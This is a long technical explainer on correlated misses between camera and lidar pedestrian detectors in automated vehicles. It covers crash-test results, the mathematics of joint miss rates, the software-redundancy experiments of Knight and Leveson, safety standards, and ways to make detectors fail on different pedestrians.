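In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, published *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), a test of three cars with automatic emergency braking. The researchers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road in the dark. They made up to three runs for each combination of mannequin clothing, street lighting and crossing direction.

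The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in only one of its 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table shows the average speed reductions for the CR-V and CX-5 with low beams, as reported in IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means that the car stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
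|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The reflective strips were on the limbs and joints of otherwise black clothes. These strips help drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for this clothing under any lighting. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have seen separate bright segments instead of a complete human shape. More light did help in some cases. Without street lighting, high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction for plain black clothes from 0% to 40%, and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

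All three cars had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey don't say which two, and they don't mention lidar in any of the cars. Only one car lacked radar, so at least one of the Honda and the Mazda had it. At least one car with both a camera and radar therefore failed to slow for the strips.

Kidd and Spivey measured only the car's response to the mannequin, so the failure could lie in either sensor, in the software that combines their data or in the rule for braking. For example, the radar may have detected something while the braking system waited for the camera to identify a pedestrian.

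The test also can't establish how strongly the two cars' failures are related. With low beams, the Honda failed to slow at all in 8 of the 12 combinations of clothing and lighting, and the Mazda in 3. All 3 were among the Honda's 8, but that would happen about 25% of the time if the Mazda's failures were spread at random across the 12 combinations. The test does show that one type of clothing can defeat two manufacturers' systems, and the Subaru's success shows that the failure is avoidable. A similar test that included a lidar and recorded each sensor's detections separately would provide much more evidence about redundancy.

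### Labels and training data

Camera and lidar detectors can also miss the same pedestrians because of how their training data is labeled. Annotators often use the lidar points to help them draw three-dimensional boxes. If a pedestrian's coat returns almost no infrared light, the annotators may not draw a box for that person. A camera detector trained on these labels will learn to treat such people as background, even when they are clearly visible in the image.

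The person in the coat will also be missing from any test that uses these labels. To check for such gaps, annotators could label a sample of camera images without seeing the lidar scans, and a sample of scans without seeing the images.

Camera and lidar detectors can also both miss kinds of pedestrians that are rare in their training data. Developers often record camera images and lidar scans on the same drives, so if those drives include nobody in a wheelchair, neither detector learns what a wheelchair user looks like. Part of the overlap that Cao and colleagues measured may come from training data, but they didn't vary the data separately from the sensors.

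### Calibration, timing and other sensor faults

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* groups camera, lidar and radar faults by root cause. The table gives examples, along with ways a camera and a lidar could fail together.

| Category | Camera | Lidar | Possible joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels | Ageing laser with a shorter range | A shared part, such as a power supply, fails |
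| Environmental | Glare, drops on the lens | Weak echoes in fog, dirt on the window | Fog, rain or mud affects both |
| Calibration | Wrong correction for lens distortion | Biased distances | Vibration moves the sensors out of alignment |
| Software | Incomplete image processing | Missing sectors after data loss | Wrong timestamps or delayed data |
| Synergistic (several causes interacting) | Condensation in a cracked lens | Faulty scanner in fog | Misalignment combined with fog |

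When a vehicle combines its camera and lidar, a small calibration error can match a pedestrian's lidar points to the wrong part of the image. If the lidar turns by 1° relative to the camera, its points shift sideways by 35 centimetres at 20 metres and by about a metre at 60 metres. An adult is half a metre wide, so at 60 metres all of the adult's lidar points would line up with the background in the image. If each sensor has its own detector, both can still detect the adult, but in different places. The vehicle then needs a rule that doesn't discard the two detections because their positions differ.

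Timing faults can hide someone from both detectors. The taxonomy comes with software that simulates faults, including delays of 0.1 to 0.8 seconds in camera or lidar data. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 11 metres during such a delay. If a fault in a shared computer delays both sensors by 0.8 seconds, the images and scans may still show an empty gap between the parked cars after the child has stepped out. Both detectors would then miss her even though they had processed their data correctly.

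The software has 41 fault routines for cameras and 27 for lidars. It processes each sensor's data independently and applies at most one fault to a frame, so testing a cause that affects both sensors requires scheduling corresponding faults in both at the same time. The severity levels are not calibrated against sensors with real damage, so the results can show which faults a system is sensitive to but not how often it will fail on the road.

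### Fusion before detection

Many vehicles combine, or fuse, camera and lidar features before looking for objects. A fused detector produces a single set of boxes, so there is no separate camera or lidar result to fall back on. In tests by Cao and colleagues, mean average precision was 65.5% for the lidar detector TransFusion-L and 67.5% for TransFusion, which also uses the cameras. They don't report how many of the pedestrians found by only one sensor were also found by the fused detector.

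*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors combining camera and lidar data at the time relied so heavily on lidar that they tended to fail when it failed. Adding the camera brought only a small improvement. These detectors could therefore miss a pedestrian who was clearly visible in the image if the lidar points were lost.

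Bad camera data can also harm a fused detector even when the lidar works normally. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested BEVFusion, a fused detector, with darkened camera images and unchanged lidar scans. Its score, which combines average precision with the accuracy of the boxes, fell from 0.6928 to 0.6787, lower than with lidar alone. With most other kinds of camera damage, BEVFusion still did better than its lidar-only version.

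These scores cover all types of object, so they don't show how many pedestrians the darkness affected. The researchers also left snow and fog out of this test because both could disturb the lidar as well as the camera, so the results are more informative about losing one sensor than about both failing together. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) is better suited to studying shared failure because it provides software that adds simulated bad weather, at several levels of severity, to both the camera and lidar data in nuScenes.

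A tester can find out which pedestrians are lost through fusion by running a camera detector, a lidar detector and a fused detector on the same scenes. If either single-sensor detector finds a pedestrian that the fused detector misses, the vehicle could have detected that person by using a separate detector for each sensor. Repeating the test with darkened images, missing lidar points and simulated fog would show whether the fused detector misses more of these pedestrians when one or both sensors get worse.

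## What shared misses do to a redundancy claim

If a vehicle brakes whenever either its camera channel or its lidar channel reports a pedestrian, a redundancy claim is about the joint miss rate, which is how often both channels miss the same pedestrian.

### From correlation to joint misses

For two channels with the same miss rate *p* and an error correlation *r*, rearranging the formula for phi gives

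joint miss rate = *r* × *p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²

The *p*² term is the rate at which both channels would miss the same pedestrian if their misses were independent, and the rest is the excess due to correlation. The table shows the result when each channel misses 1% of pedestrians.

| Error correlation | Missed by both | Multiple of the independent rate | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|---|
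| 0 | 0.01% | 1 | 100-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 | 50-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 | 9-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 | 3-fold |
| 1 | 1% | 100 | None |

If two channels each miss 1% of people, even a correlation of 0.01 between their misses doubles the joint miss rate compared with independent misses. At a correlation of 0.3, each channel misses 31% of the people the other misses.

If two detectors each miss a fraction *p* of pedestrians, and their misses have correlation *r*, adding the second detector reduces misses by a factor of 1 / (*r*(1 − *p*) + *p*). When *p* is small, this is close to 1/*r*, so with a correlation of 0.3 the second detector can't reduce misses much more than threefold, however good both detectors are.

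The correlation can change as the detectors improve. Suppose both channels always miss the same 0.5% of pedestrians and independently miss 10% of the rest. Phi is then only 0.04. If engineers reduce the independent miss rate to 0.5%, phi rises to 0.50, because the shared misses are now half of each channel's misses. Testers should therefore measure the correlation at the thresholds the vehicle will use. The phi of 0.31 from the comparison by Cao and colleagues is for detectors that each missed more than half of the pedestrians, so it doesn't predict phi for a pair that misses 1%.

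A pair of channels also produces more false alarms than one channel. If each produces 0.1 per image, the pair may produce 0.2, so it is fairer to compare the pair with a single channel whose threshold is lowered until it also produces 0.2. If that reduces the single channel's miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, a pair whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 is only 1.6 times better.

### Redundancy and the amount of testing

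Engineers also hope that redundancy will reduce the testing a vehicle needs. Gottschalk and colleagues examined this using German traffic data from 2019, when there was about one death per 250 million kilometres. In their most favourable case, an automated vehicle has to be ten times safer than human drivers, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of its fatal accidents. This means perception errors can cause one fatal accident every 5 billion kilometres. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence takes about three times that distance, or 15 billion kilometres, even if no accident occurs during the test. With one image every 10 metres, that is 1.5 trillion images, which would cost at least €1.16 trillion to label, a third of Germany's 2019 GDP.

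If two subsystems fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so a pair that may fail once in 5 billion kilometres allows each subsystem to fail once in about 71,000 kilometres. Testing both separately, each at a slightly stricter confidence level, takes about 520,000 kilometres in total, nearly 29,000 times less than the direct test.

That figure depends on what counts as failing together. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate probabilities per kilometre, so two failures in the same kilometre count as a joint failure. Calculating them per 10-metre image instead would make the saving ten times larger.

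A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems' failures removes most of the reduction in test distance. At such low failure rates *p*² is negligible, so the joint failure rate is about 0.01 × *p*. Each subsystem may then fail only 100 times as often as the pair, so the test can be at most 100 times shorter, which leaves at least 150 million kilometres. If the subsystems are tested separately at the stricter confidence level, the test is only about 40 times shorter.

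The developer would also have to prove that the correlation is low. To keep the full saving, the developer needs a correlation about as small as each subsystem's failure rate, 0.000014 per kilometre. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving such a low value takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

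Evidence of correlation comes from joint failures, and every joint failure is a failure of the whole system. Proving even a limit of 0.01 would take about 300 failures of one subsystem without a joint failure. Collecting them would take 15 billion kilometres at one failure per 50 million kilometres, the highest rate the 150-million-kilometre test allows for.

The argument rests on several assumptions:

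- Both subsystems have the same failure rate, and either can trigger a response without the other.
- The test ends without a fatal accident.
- Images 10 metres apart are independent. The less favourable case uses images 1 metre apart.
- Every image counts, including those that look safe, because fatal accidents have begun in situations that people would consider harmless.

Gottschalk and colleagues describe some of their numbers as ad hoc, and their least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many images as the most favourable one. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed by a factor of roughly 100. But these choices change the data needed for the direct test and for the proof of low correlation by similar factors, so the proof still wouldn't be a shortcut.

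Butler and Finelli similarly argue, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish that software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

Measuring the overlap between today's detectors is much easier, because they miss people far more often than vehicles have fatal accidents. If two detectors each miss 1% of the same 10,000 people, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, they will both miss about 31 of those people. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about one.

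### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes an experiment with 27 separately written programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Students at two universities wrote the programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested 28th program.

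Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the versions failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 inputs on which at least two fail, but there were 1,255. On two inputs, eight versions failed together. The excess over 126 is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One version failed on 323 inputs, and another from the other university failed on all of these and 613 more. Phi for this pair is 0.59, but running the worse version alongside the better one would have prevented none of the better one's failures. The better version shared no failures with a third, which failed on 92 inputs.

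Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. But Knight and Leveson later found that faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. Two detectors could likewise miss the same child for different reasons, one because it never proposed a box and the other because it scored her box too low.

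The experiment led to a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who advocated running several versions of a program, and three of his former students. They argued that the students who wrote the programs for the experiment had worked casually, that the testing was inadequate and that the problem was too small. In their own experiment, which used a stricter development process, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

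In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their versions had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, less often than those in the other experiments with published rates. The 200 test cases were an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their programs. They also noted that the UCLA experiment had published no failure rates and hadn't tested for independence. Its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

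They also cite a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which found that failures weren't independent either. Its team included one of the critics. The paper on that experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that experience with hardware doesn't settle the question, because redundancy works well when parts wear out independently, but faults in a design need not cause independent failures.

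The evidence against independence is convincing for these programs. Knight and Leveson say only a controlled experiment could show whether a stricter process would have reduced the overlap. Their conclusion was narrower than some critics suggested. They rejected independence for one small program and did not claim that using several versions is useless.

### Why the claim should cover each slice

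The results for children showed that the overall phi can hide a problem in a small group. The invented test below has 40,400 pedestrians, 400 of whom are half-hidden children at dusk.

| | Half-hidden children at dusk | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 40,000 | 40,400 |
| Missed by each channel | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| Missed by both | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Phi | 0.90 | 0 | 0.08 |
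| Improvement over one channel | 1.05-fold | 20-fold | 7.6-fold |

Overall, phi is only 0.08, and the second channel reduces misses from 2,200 to 290. But among the children, it reduces misses only from 200 to 190. The children make up 1% of all the pedestrians but about two-thirds of the pedestrians that both channels miss.

The average also depends on where the vehicle drives. If these children made up 5% of the pedestrians on its route, the overall joint miss rate would rise from 0.7% to 2.6%, and the improvement over one channel would fall to 2.8-fold. The rates within each slice would stay the same, so they are a better basis for a claim about a new route.

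According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, a vehicle's perception may be adequate overall but insufficient in one region around it. Position relative to the vehicle is therefore another useful attribute for slices.

A claim that the camera and lidar are redundant is too vague to test unless it gives the joint miss rate for a slice, its confidence interval, the number of separate people tested and the thresholds of both channels. For example, the claim might be that the channels together miss at most 2% of half-hidden children between 10 and 30 metres away at dusk.

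### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assigns each safety requirement one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D, the strictest. A developer can sometimes meet a strict requirement with two redundant elements that each have a lower level. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the standard's vocabulary, calls this ASIL decomposition and requires the elements to have "sufficient independence", but the definition gives no numerical limit.

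Each element must also meet the original requirement by itself, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. If the elements aren't sufficiently independent, both keep the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* quotes the standard's definition of dependent failures, which matches the comparison between *j* and *ab*. Failures are dependent if the probability that they occur together isn't the product of their separate probabilities. They include common cause failures, such as a power fault that stops both sensors, and cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's. A dependent failure analysis is a search for single causes that could defeat the required independence.

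An engineer could complete this analysis for every cable and clock and still not discover that the detectors miss the child between the parked cars. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, and both sensors may be working normally when this happens. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a detector's mistakes fall under a complementary standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as built but aren't good enough.

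Under ISO 21448, developers look for such weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, according to a summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). They also set a criterion for acceptable remaining risk, test known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the vehicle after release. For two channels, it makes sense to record which conditions, such as dusk or occlusion, trigger misses in both.

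Betschinske and colleagues think redundancy could reduce test driving, but warn that overlooked dependencies can invalidate the result. The developer needs a detailed model of the system and a documented analysis of independence. They expect the approach to work mostly for parts of a system, because a fully independent second channel for something as complex as emergency braking is usually too expensive.

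They also note that ISO 21448 sets no confidence level and uses 67% in its worked example. When a test finds no failures, raising the confidence from 67% to 95% takes about 2.7 times as much data, so a redundancy claim should state its confidence level.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, specifically covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is meant to be used with the other two standards, so a developer with two learned detectors should consult all three.

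Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) address the same problem for driverless freight trains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They propose two redundant channels, one of them without AI, and require a statistical test of the channels' independence. Such a test needs enough data to detect a dependence large enough to matter. If one joint miss is expected by chance, finding three would not be significant at the 5% level.

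### Tracking, distance and partial independence

Joint misses in single frames matter even though a vehicle sees each pedestrian many times, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame usually hides them in the next. If a channel misses a child in 30% of frames and the frames are independent, it will miss her in five successive frames only 0.2% of the time. But if misses in successive frames have a correlation of 0.9, the formula for two channels, applied to two frames, gives a 28% chance that the channel misses her in both, so the second frame hardly helps.

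Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after the vehicle has driven 10 metres. If so, a vehicle that first has a view of the child from 20 metres away gets only about two independent chances to detect her. Tracking software can follow her through later misses, but only after at least one channel has detected her.

Counting misses frame by frame can also make two channels look better than they are. Suppose each channel reports a pedestrian only after detecting them in two successive frames. If the camera detects the child in every odd frame and the lidar in every even frame, no frame has a joint miss, but neither channel ever reports her. The tester should also count misses per person. A channel misses someone if it hasn't reported them by the last moment at which braking would prevent a collision.

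The distance at which a miss becomes dangerous depends on speed, so this rule also answers the objection that distant misses matter less. A miss at 80 metres may be harmless if the vehicle finds the person at 60 metres. An automatic emergency brake needs roughly 22 metres at 30 km/h, according to Feifel and colleagues. At 60 km/h it would need two to four times as much, or 44 to 88 metres, because the distance driven before braking doubles and the braking distance quadruples. Many joint misses are far away, and many of those would matter at that speed. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, both detectors missed 5% of objects within 10 metres and 58% of those beyond 50 metres.

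A third objection is that channels can be useful without being fully independent, and Knight and Leveson's results support it. Their single versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001%, but voting still reduced the failure rate about 17-fold. Littlewood and colleagues report a smaller, tenfold improvement for the same programs.

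Instead of asking for independence, a developer can decide how many joint misses are acceptable. If *J* is the highest acceptable joint miss rate, the correlation may be at most

(*J* − *p*²) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

If each channel misses 1% of people and the allowed joint miss rate *J* is 0.1%, the correlation between their misses can be up to 0.09. If each misses only 0.5%, the correlation can be up to 0.20. Better detectors can therefore meet the same limit with more correlated misses, although improving them may also raise the correlation.

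In the invented test, each channel misses half of the half-hidden children. Even if the misses were independent, the vehicle would still miss a quarter of them, so reducing the correlation would not be enough. At least one detector has to get better at finding these children.

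## Making channels fail on different pedestrians

Once engineers know from a test which pedestrians both channels often miss, they can change a detector's architecture, training data or sensor, or change the rule that combines the channels. The best choice depends on why both channels miss these people, so engineers should look at the joint misses first.

| What the joint misses have in common | Change most likely to help |
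|---|---|
| Two camera detectors both delete the box of a person standing behind another | Replace one with a detector that doesn't use NMS |
| The person hardly stands out in the camera image | Add a lidar channel |
| The person covers few pixels and returns few lidar points | Use a higher-resolution camera or lidar |
| The training data contain few such people | Add examples of them |
| A parked car hides most of the person | Place a sensor elsewhere on the vehicle, or drive more slowly |

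### Another architecture

In the character-recognition experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, changing the architecture had almost no effect on the correlation between two networks' errors. But the architectures differed only slightly, with two convolutional layers in one network and three in the other, so the result is little evidence of what would happen when pairing a YOLO model with a transformer detector.

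Nagao and Machida tested larger differences between detectors. They ran seven detectors (three YOLO versions, SSD, RetinaNet, FCOS and the transformer detector RT-DETR) on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For pairs of YOLO models, shared errors made up 14.5% to 15.6% of the objects counted, compared with only 7.1% for FCOS and SSD. They conclude that detectors with different architectures complement each other better than detectors with similar ones.

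Their results only partly fit this conclusion. SSD and YOLOv5n have different designs but had the most shared errors of any pair, at 15.8%. Every pair that included FCOS or RT-DETR shared fewer errors than every pair without them, so the lower overlap may come from something specific to these two detectors rather than from how much the designs differ.

False alarms are a possible explanation, because the coverage score used for these figures rises when only one detector makes a false alarm. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring how many detectors fail on the same annotated object.

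FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of any pair, but when a detection from either one counted, their mean average precision was 0.551, lower than the 0.570 of FCOS alone. The best pairs reached 0.591, barely above the 0.588 of RetinaNet alone. These scores cover all object types in one simulated town, and the study included no two-stage detector.

### Other training data

Gottschalk and colleagues also varied the training data. They trained pairs of networks on EMNIST, which contains handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. They repeated each combination of training data, architecture and starting weights ten times. In the table, the share of images that both networks got wrong can be calculated from the other two rows for each dataset, if both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

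| | Same training data | Separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, error correlation | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| EMNIST, average accuracy | 91.2% | 89.7% |
| EMNIST, both wrong | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, error correlation | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, average accuracy | 72.2% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, both wrong | 23% | 26% |

Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation between their errors, but it hardly changed their joint errors on EMNIST and increased them on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on separate data were less accurate, and their additional errors were often on different images, which lowered the correlation without making the pair more reliable.

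It is unclear why the accuracy was lower. Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half of the data to keep the comparison fair. In that case, networks trained on the same half should be about as accurate as networks trained on different halves. The 6-point gap on CIFAR-10 suggests that the networks with the same data may have had more of it. If so, the experiment compares sharing all the images with splitting them, and splitting brought no benefit. A developer who can collect a second full dataset might do better.

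Differences in difficulty explain only part of the correlation. The researchers sorted the letters into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were about them. In the most uncertain group, the correlation was still about 0.45 with the same data and 0.27 with separate data.

New images won't help if they have the same gaps as the old ones. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research traced many shared software faults to ambiguities and omissions in the specification that all the programmers worked from. Annotation instructions could have a similar effect. If annotators in two cities follow instructions to skip people behind glass, detectors trained on either city's images will learn to ignore people in bus shelters.

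### Training detectors to make different errors

Engineers can add a penalty for shared errors during training to encourage networks to make different ones. Gottschalk and colleagues did this for pairs of networks on EMNIST. If one network misreads an M as an N, the penalty increases with the probability that the other network assigns to N.

A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. The researchers calculated this accuracy by adding the two networks' scores, so it isn't the share of letters that at least one network read correctly. The strongest penalty lowered the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average individual accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

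They also trained five networks together. Without the penalty, the average correlation was 0.70, and 96% of the letters were read correctly by at least one network. A moderate penalty lowered the correlation to 0.53 and raised that share to 97%. A stronger one lowered the correlation to 0.43, but one network's accuracy dropped to 39%, and the share fell to 93%.

This penalty would work differently in a pedestrian detector. Two letter-reading networks can satisfy it by making different mistakes, such as one reading an M as an N and the other reading it as a W. A pedestrian detector can only label a given image region as pedestrian or background. If one detector labels a pedestrian as background, the penalty pushes the other towards the correct label. In effect, each detector trains harder on the people the other misses. This might reduce joint misses, but it would need testing with real detectors.

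*Situation Monitor* (2024) uses a similar method to recognise unfamiliar inputs rather than to reduce shared misses. It adds a diversity term to the training of DINO-DETR, a transformer detector.

Large networks may also benefit less from diversity than small ones. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe (2023) studied nearly 600 groups of image classifiers and found that encouraging members to differ often made groups of large networks perform worse. In a comparison of over 1,000 groups, using larger networks helped far more than mixing architectures or training methods, even though the larger networks often differed less. These findings may not fully apply to vehicles, because groups of classifiers usually average their outputs, whereas a vehicle can react to a single detection. They are still a good reason to try a better detector before trying one that is only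 different.

### More examples of the weak slice

If both detectors are weak on half-hidden children, the obvious remedy is to train them on more half-hidden children. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in their tests, where detectors had the most difficulty with pedestrians whose lower body was hidden, typically by a vehicle.

Evidence that training on targeted images improves detection of such a slice is hard to find for pedestrians. The closest result comes from the small YOLO model, whose weakness on people with a hidden left ankle shrank after extra training on CityPersons. But CityPersons is a general street dataset, and the model's overall miss rate didn't improve.

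Training both channels on the same new examples can raise the correlation between their misses. The following invented test compares the misses of a camera channel and a lidar channel on 1,000 half-hidden children before and after such training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each channel | 300 | 150 |
| Missed by both | 120 | 75 |
| Joint misses if independent | 90 | 22.5 |
| Phi | 0.14 | 0.41 |

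The new examples mostly corrected misses that the channels didn't share. The number of children that each channel missed but the other found fell from 180 to 75. Phi nearly tripled, but the training was worthwhile because the vehicle now misses 45 fewer children.

Reusing the old correlation is dangerous. An engineer who measured the new miss rate of 15% but assumed that phi was still 0.14 would predict about 41 joint misses instead of 75.

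*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a measure that shows this change. "Redundancy effectiveness" is the improvement a group of programs achieves divided by the improvement expected if they failed independently. The paper defines it for majority voting, but the idea also works for two channels. Before the training, the second channel reduced the misses from 300 to 120. Independent failures would have reduced them to 90, so the redundancy effectiveness was 86%. After the training, it was 59%. The second channel adds less than before, although the pair is better.

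Training only one channel on the new examples might keep the two channels' misses more different, but the other channel would not improve. A developer can train three versions, with the new data in the camera channel, the lidar channel or both, and choose the one with the fewest joint misses at the same number of false alarms.

### Another sensor

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors with 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional handwritten digits. They gave five networks flat pictures of the same digit, each from a different angle. The networks' errors had an average correlation of about 0.25, much lower than for the five networks that read identical images of letters.

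The networks were also much weaker. Each was right for only 70% to 82% of the digits, probably because some digits are hard to read from some angles. For 97% of the digits, at least one of the five networks was right, and adding the penalty for shared errors didn't raise this figure. The researchers don't report results for a group of networks that all saw the digits from the same angle, so part of the difference in correlation may come from the dataset rather than the separate views.

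The best evidence for real sensors is still the phi of about 0.31 that Cao and colleagues found for pedestrians. In their tests, using a stronger detector for either lidar or camera reduced the share of objects that both sensors missed.

### Voting rules and false alarms

*Ensemble Methods for Object Detection* (Casado-García and Heras) describes three rules for combining detectors. The method groups boxes of the same class that overlap with an IoU above 0.5. Depending on the rule, it then keeps a group if any detector, more than half of the detectors, or all of them contributed to it.

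To compare the errors each rule produces, suppose three detectors each miss 55% of the pedestrians in a hard slice, which contains a tenth of all pedestrians, and 5% of the rest, for 10% overall. Within each group, their misses are independent. Each detector produces 100 false alarms per 1,000 images. Any two detectors share 10 of these, including 4 that all three share.

| Rule | Missed | Missed if independent overall | False alarms per 1,000 images |
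|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| One of two | 3.3% | 1% | 190 |
| Two of two | 16.8% | 19% | 10 |
| One of three | 1.7% | 0.1% | 274 |
| Two of three | 6.4% | 2.8% | 22 |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree gives fewer misses overall and far fewer false alarms than using one detector, but it does slightly worse on the hard slice, where the vehicle would miss 57% of pedestrians instead of 55%. A majority vote helps only where each detector is right more than half the time, so it can fail the people for whom the developer wanted redundancy.

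Because the two-of-three rule produces so few false alarms, a developer could lower all three confidence thresholds until it also produces 100, and it would then miss fewer people. The rules should be compared at equal numbers of false alarms.

Casado-García and Heras counted both kinds of error in microscope images of leaf pores. They ran one YOLO model on nine transformed versions of each image, such as flipped or rotated copies, and combined the results.

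| Rule | Pores missed, of 17,839 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,239 | 2,341 |
| Any version | 836 | 3,600 |
| Majority of versions | 1,330 | 1,551 |
| All versions | 5,567 | 589 |

Accepting a detection from any version removed a third of the misses but increased false alarms by 54%. The researchers also combined different detectors on the everyday pictures in Pascal VOC. Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO each had an average precision of 0.70 for people. Accepting a detection from any of the three raised it to 0.78, a majority vote left it at 0.70, and requiring all three to agree lowered it to 0.62. The researchers explain that accepting any detection worked best because the individual detectors produced few false alarms but missed different objects.

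Softer rules adjust confidence scores instead of counting votes. Jordão, de Souza and Schwartz (2016) lower the score of a pedestrian detection when other detectors find nothing in the same place. Weighted boxes fusion averages overlapping boxes and adjusts the score according to how many detectors contributed (*Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, 2026).

These methods can turn a rule that accepts a detection from either channel into one that nearly requires both. Suppose only the lidar channel detects the child between the parked cars, with a score of 0.5, and the software halves the score because the camera channel reported nothing. The score falls to 0.25, so at a threshold of 0.3 the vehicle discards the only detection of her. *DRAFE* (2026), a method for combining two transformer detectors, keeps selected detections from the second detector even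 if the first has no match for them. A developer who uses such a rule needs to know how many of the pedestrians detected by only one channel are kept.

Rules that require channels to agree also depend on how the software matches their detections. If the camera channel places a child a metre further away than the lidar channel does, the software may treat the two detections as different people, leaving both unconfirmed. A vehicle could use different rules for different responses, slowing down when one channel detects a pedestrian and braking hard when two do.

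### Testing the pair again

After any of these changes, the tester has to measure the joint misses again, running both the old and new pairs on pedestrians that the developers haven't used and that aren't in the new training data. If a slice was picked because it had the most joint misses out of 50, part of that number is probably due to chance, so the slice would tend to look better in a new test even if the detectors hadn't changed.

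Suppose the new test contains 1,000 half-hidden children, each counted once however many frames they appear in. The old pair misses 120 and the new pair misses 75. The tester should also count the children whose result changed. If the new pair finds 60 that the old pair missed and misses 15 that the old pair found, the result changed for 75 children. If the two pairs were equally good, about half of these changes would be in each direction, give or take 4 or 5, so 60 is strong evidence that the new pair is better. The tester should examine the 15 new joint misses more closely, because they may have a cause that the old detectors handled well.

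The retest should follow these steps:

1. Set both channels' thresholds again, so that the old and new pairs produce the same number of false alarms under the vehicle's voting rule.
2. Count the joint misses in every slice, including those that the change wasn't meant to affect.
3. Calculate phi again instead of reusing the old value.
4. If the change added or replaced a sensor, repeat the test with simulated faults, including combinations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* warns that fault monitors designed for single faults may miss an outside disturbance that coincides with wear inside a sensor.

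Later updates need the same test, even if they change only one channel. A new camera detector with a lower miss rate could still miss some children that the old one found, and the lidar channel may miss those children too.
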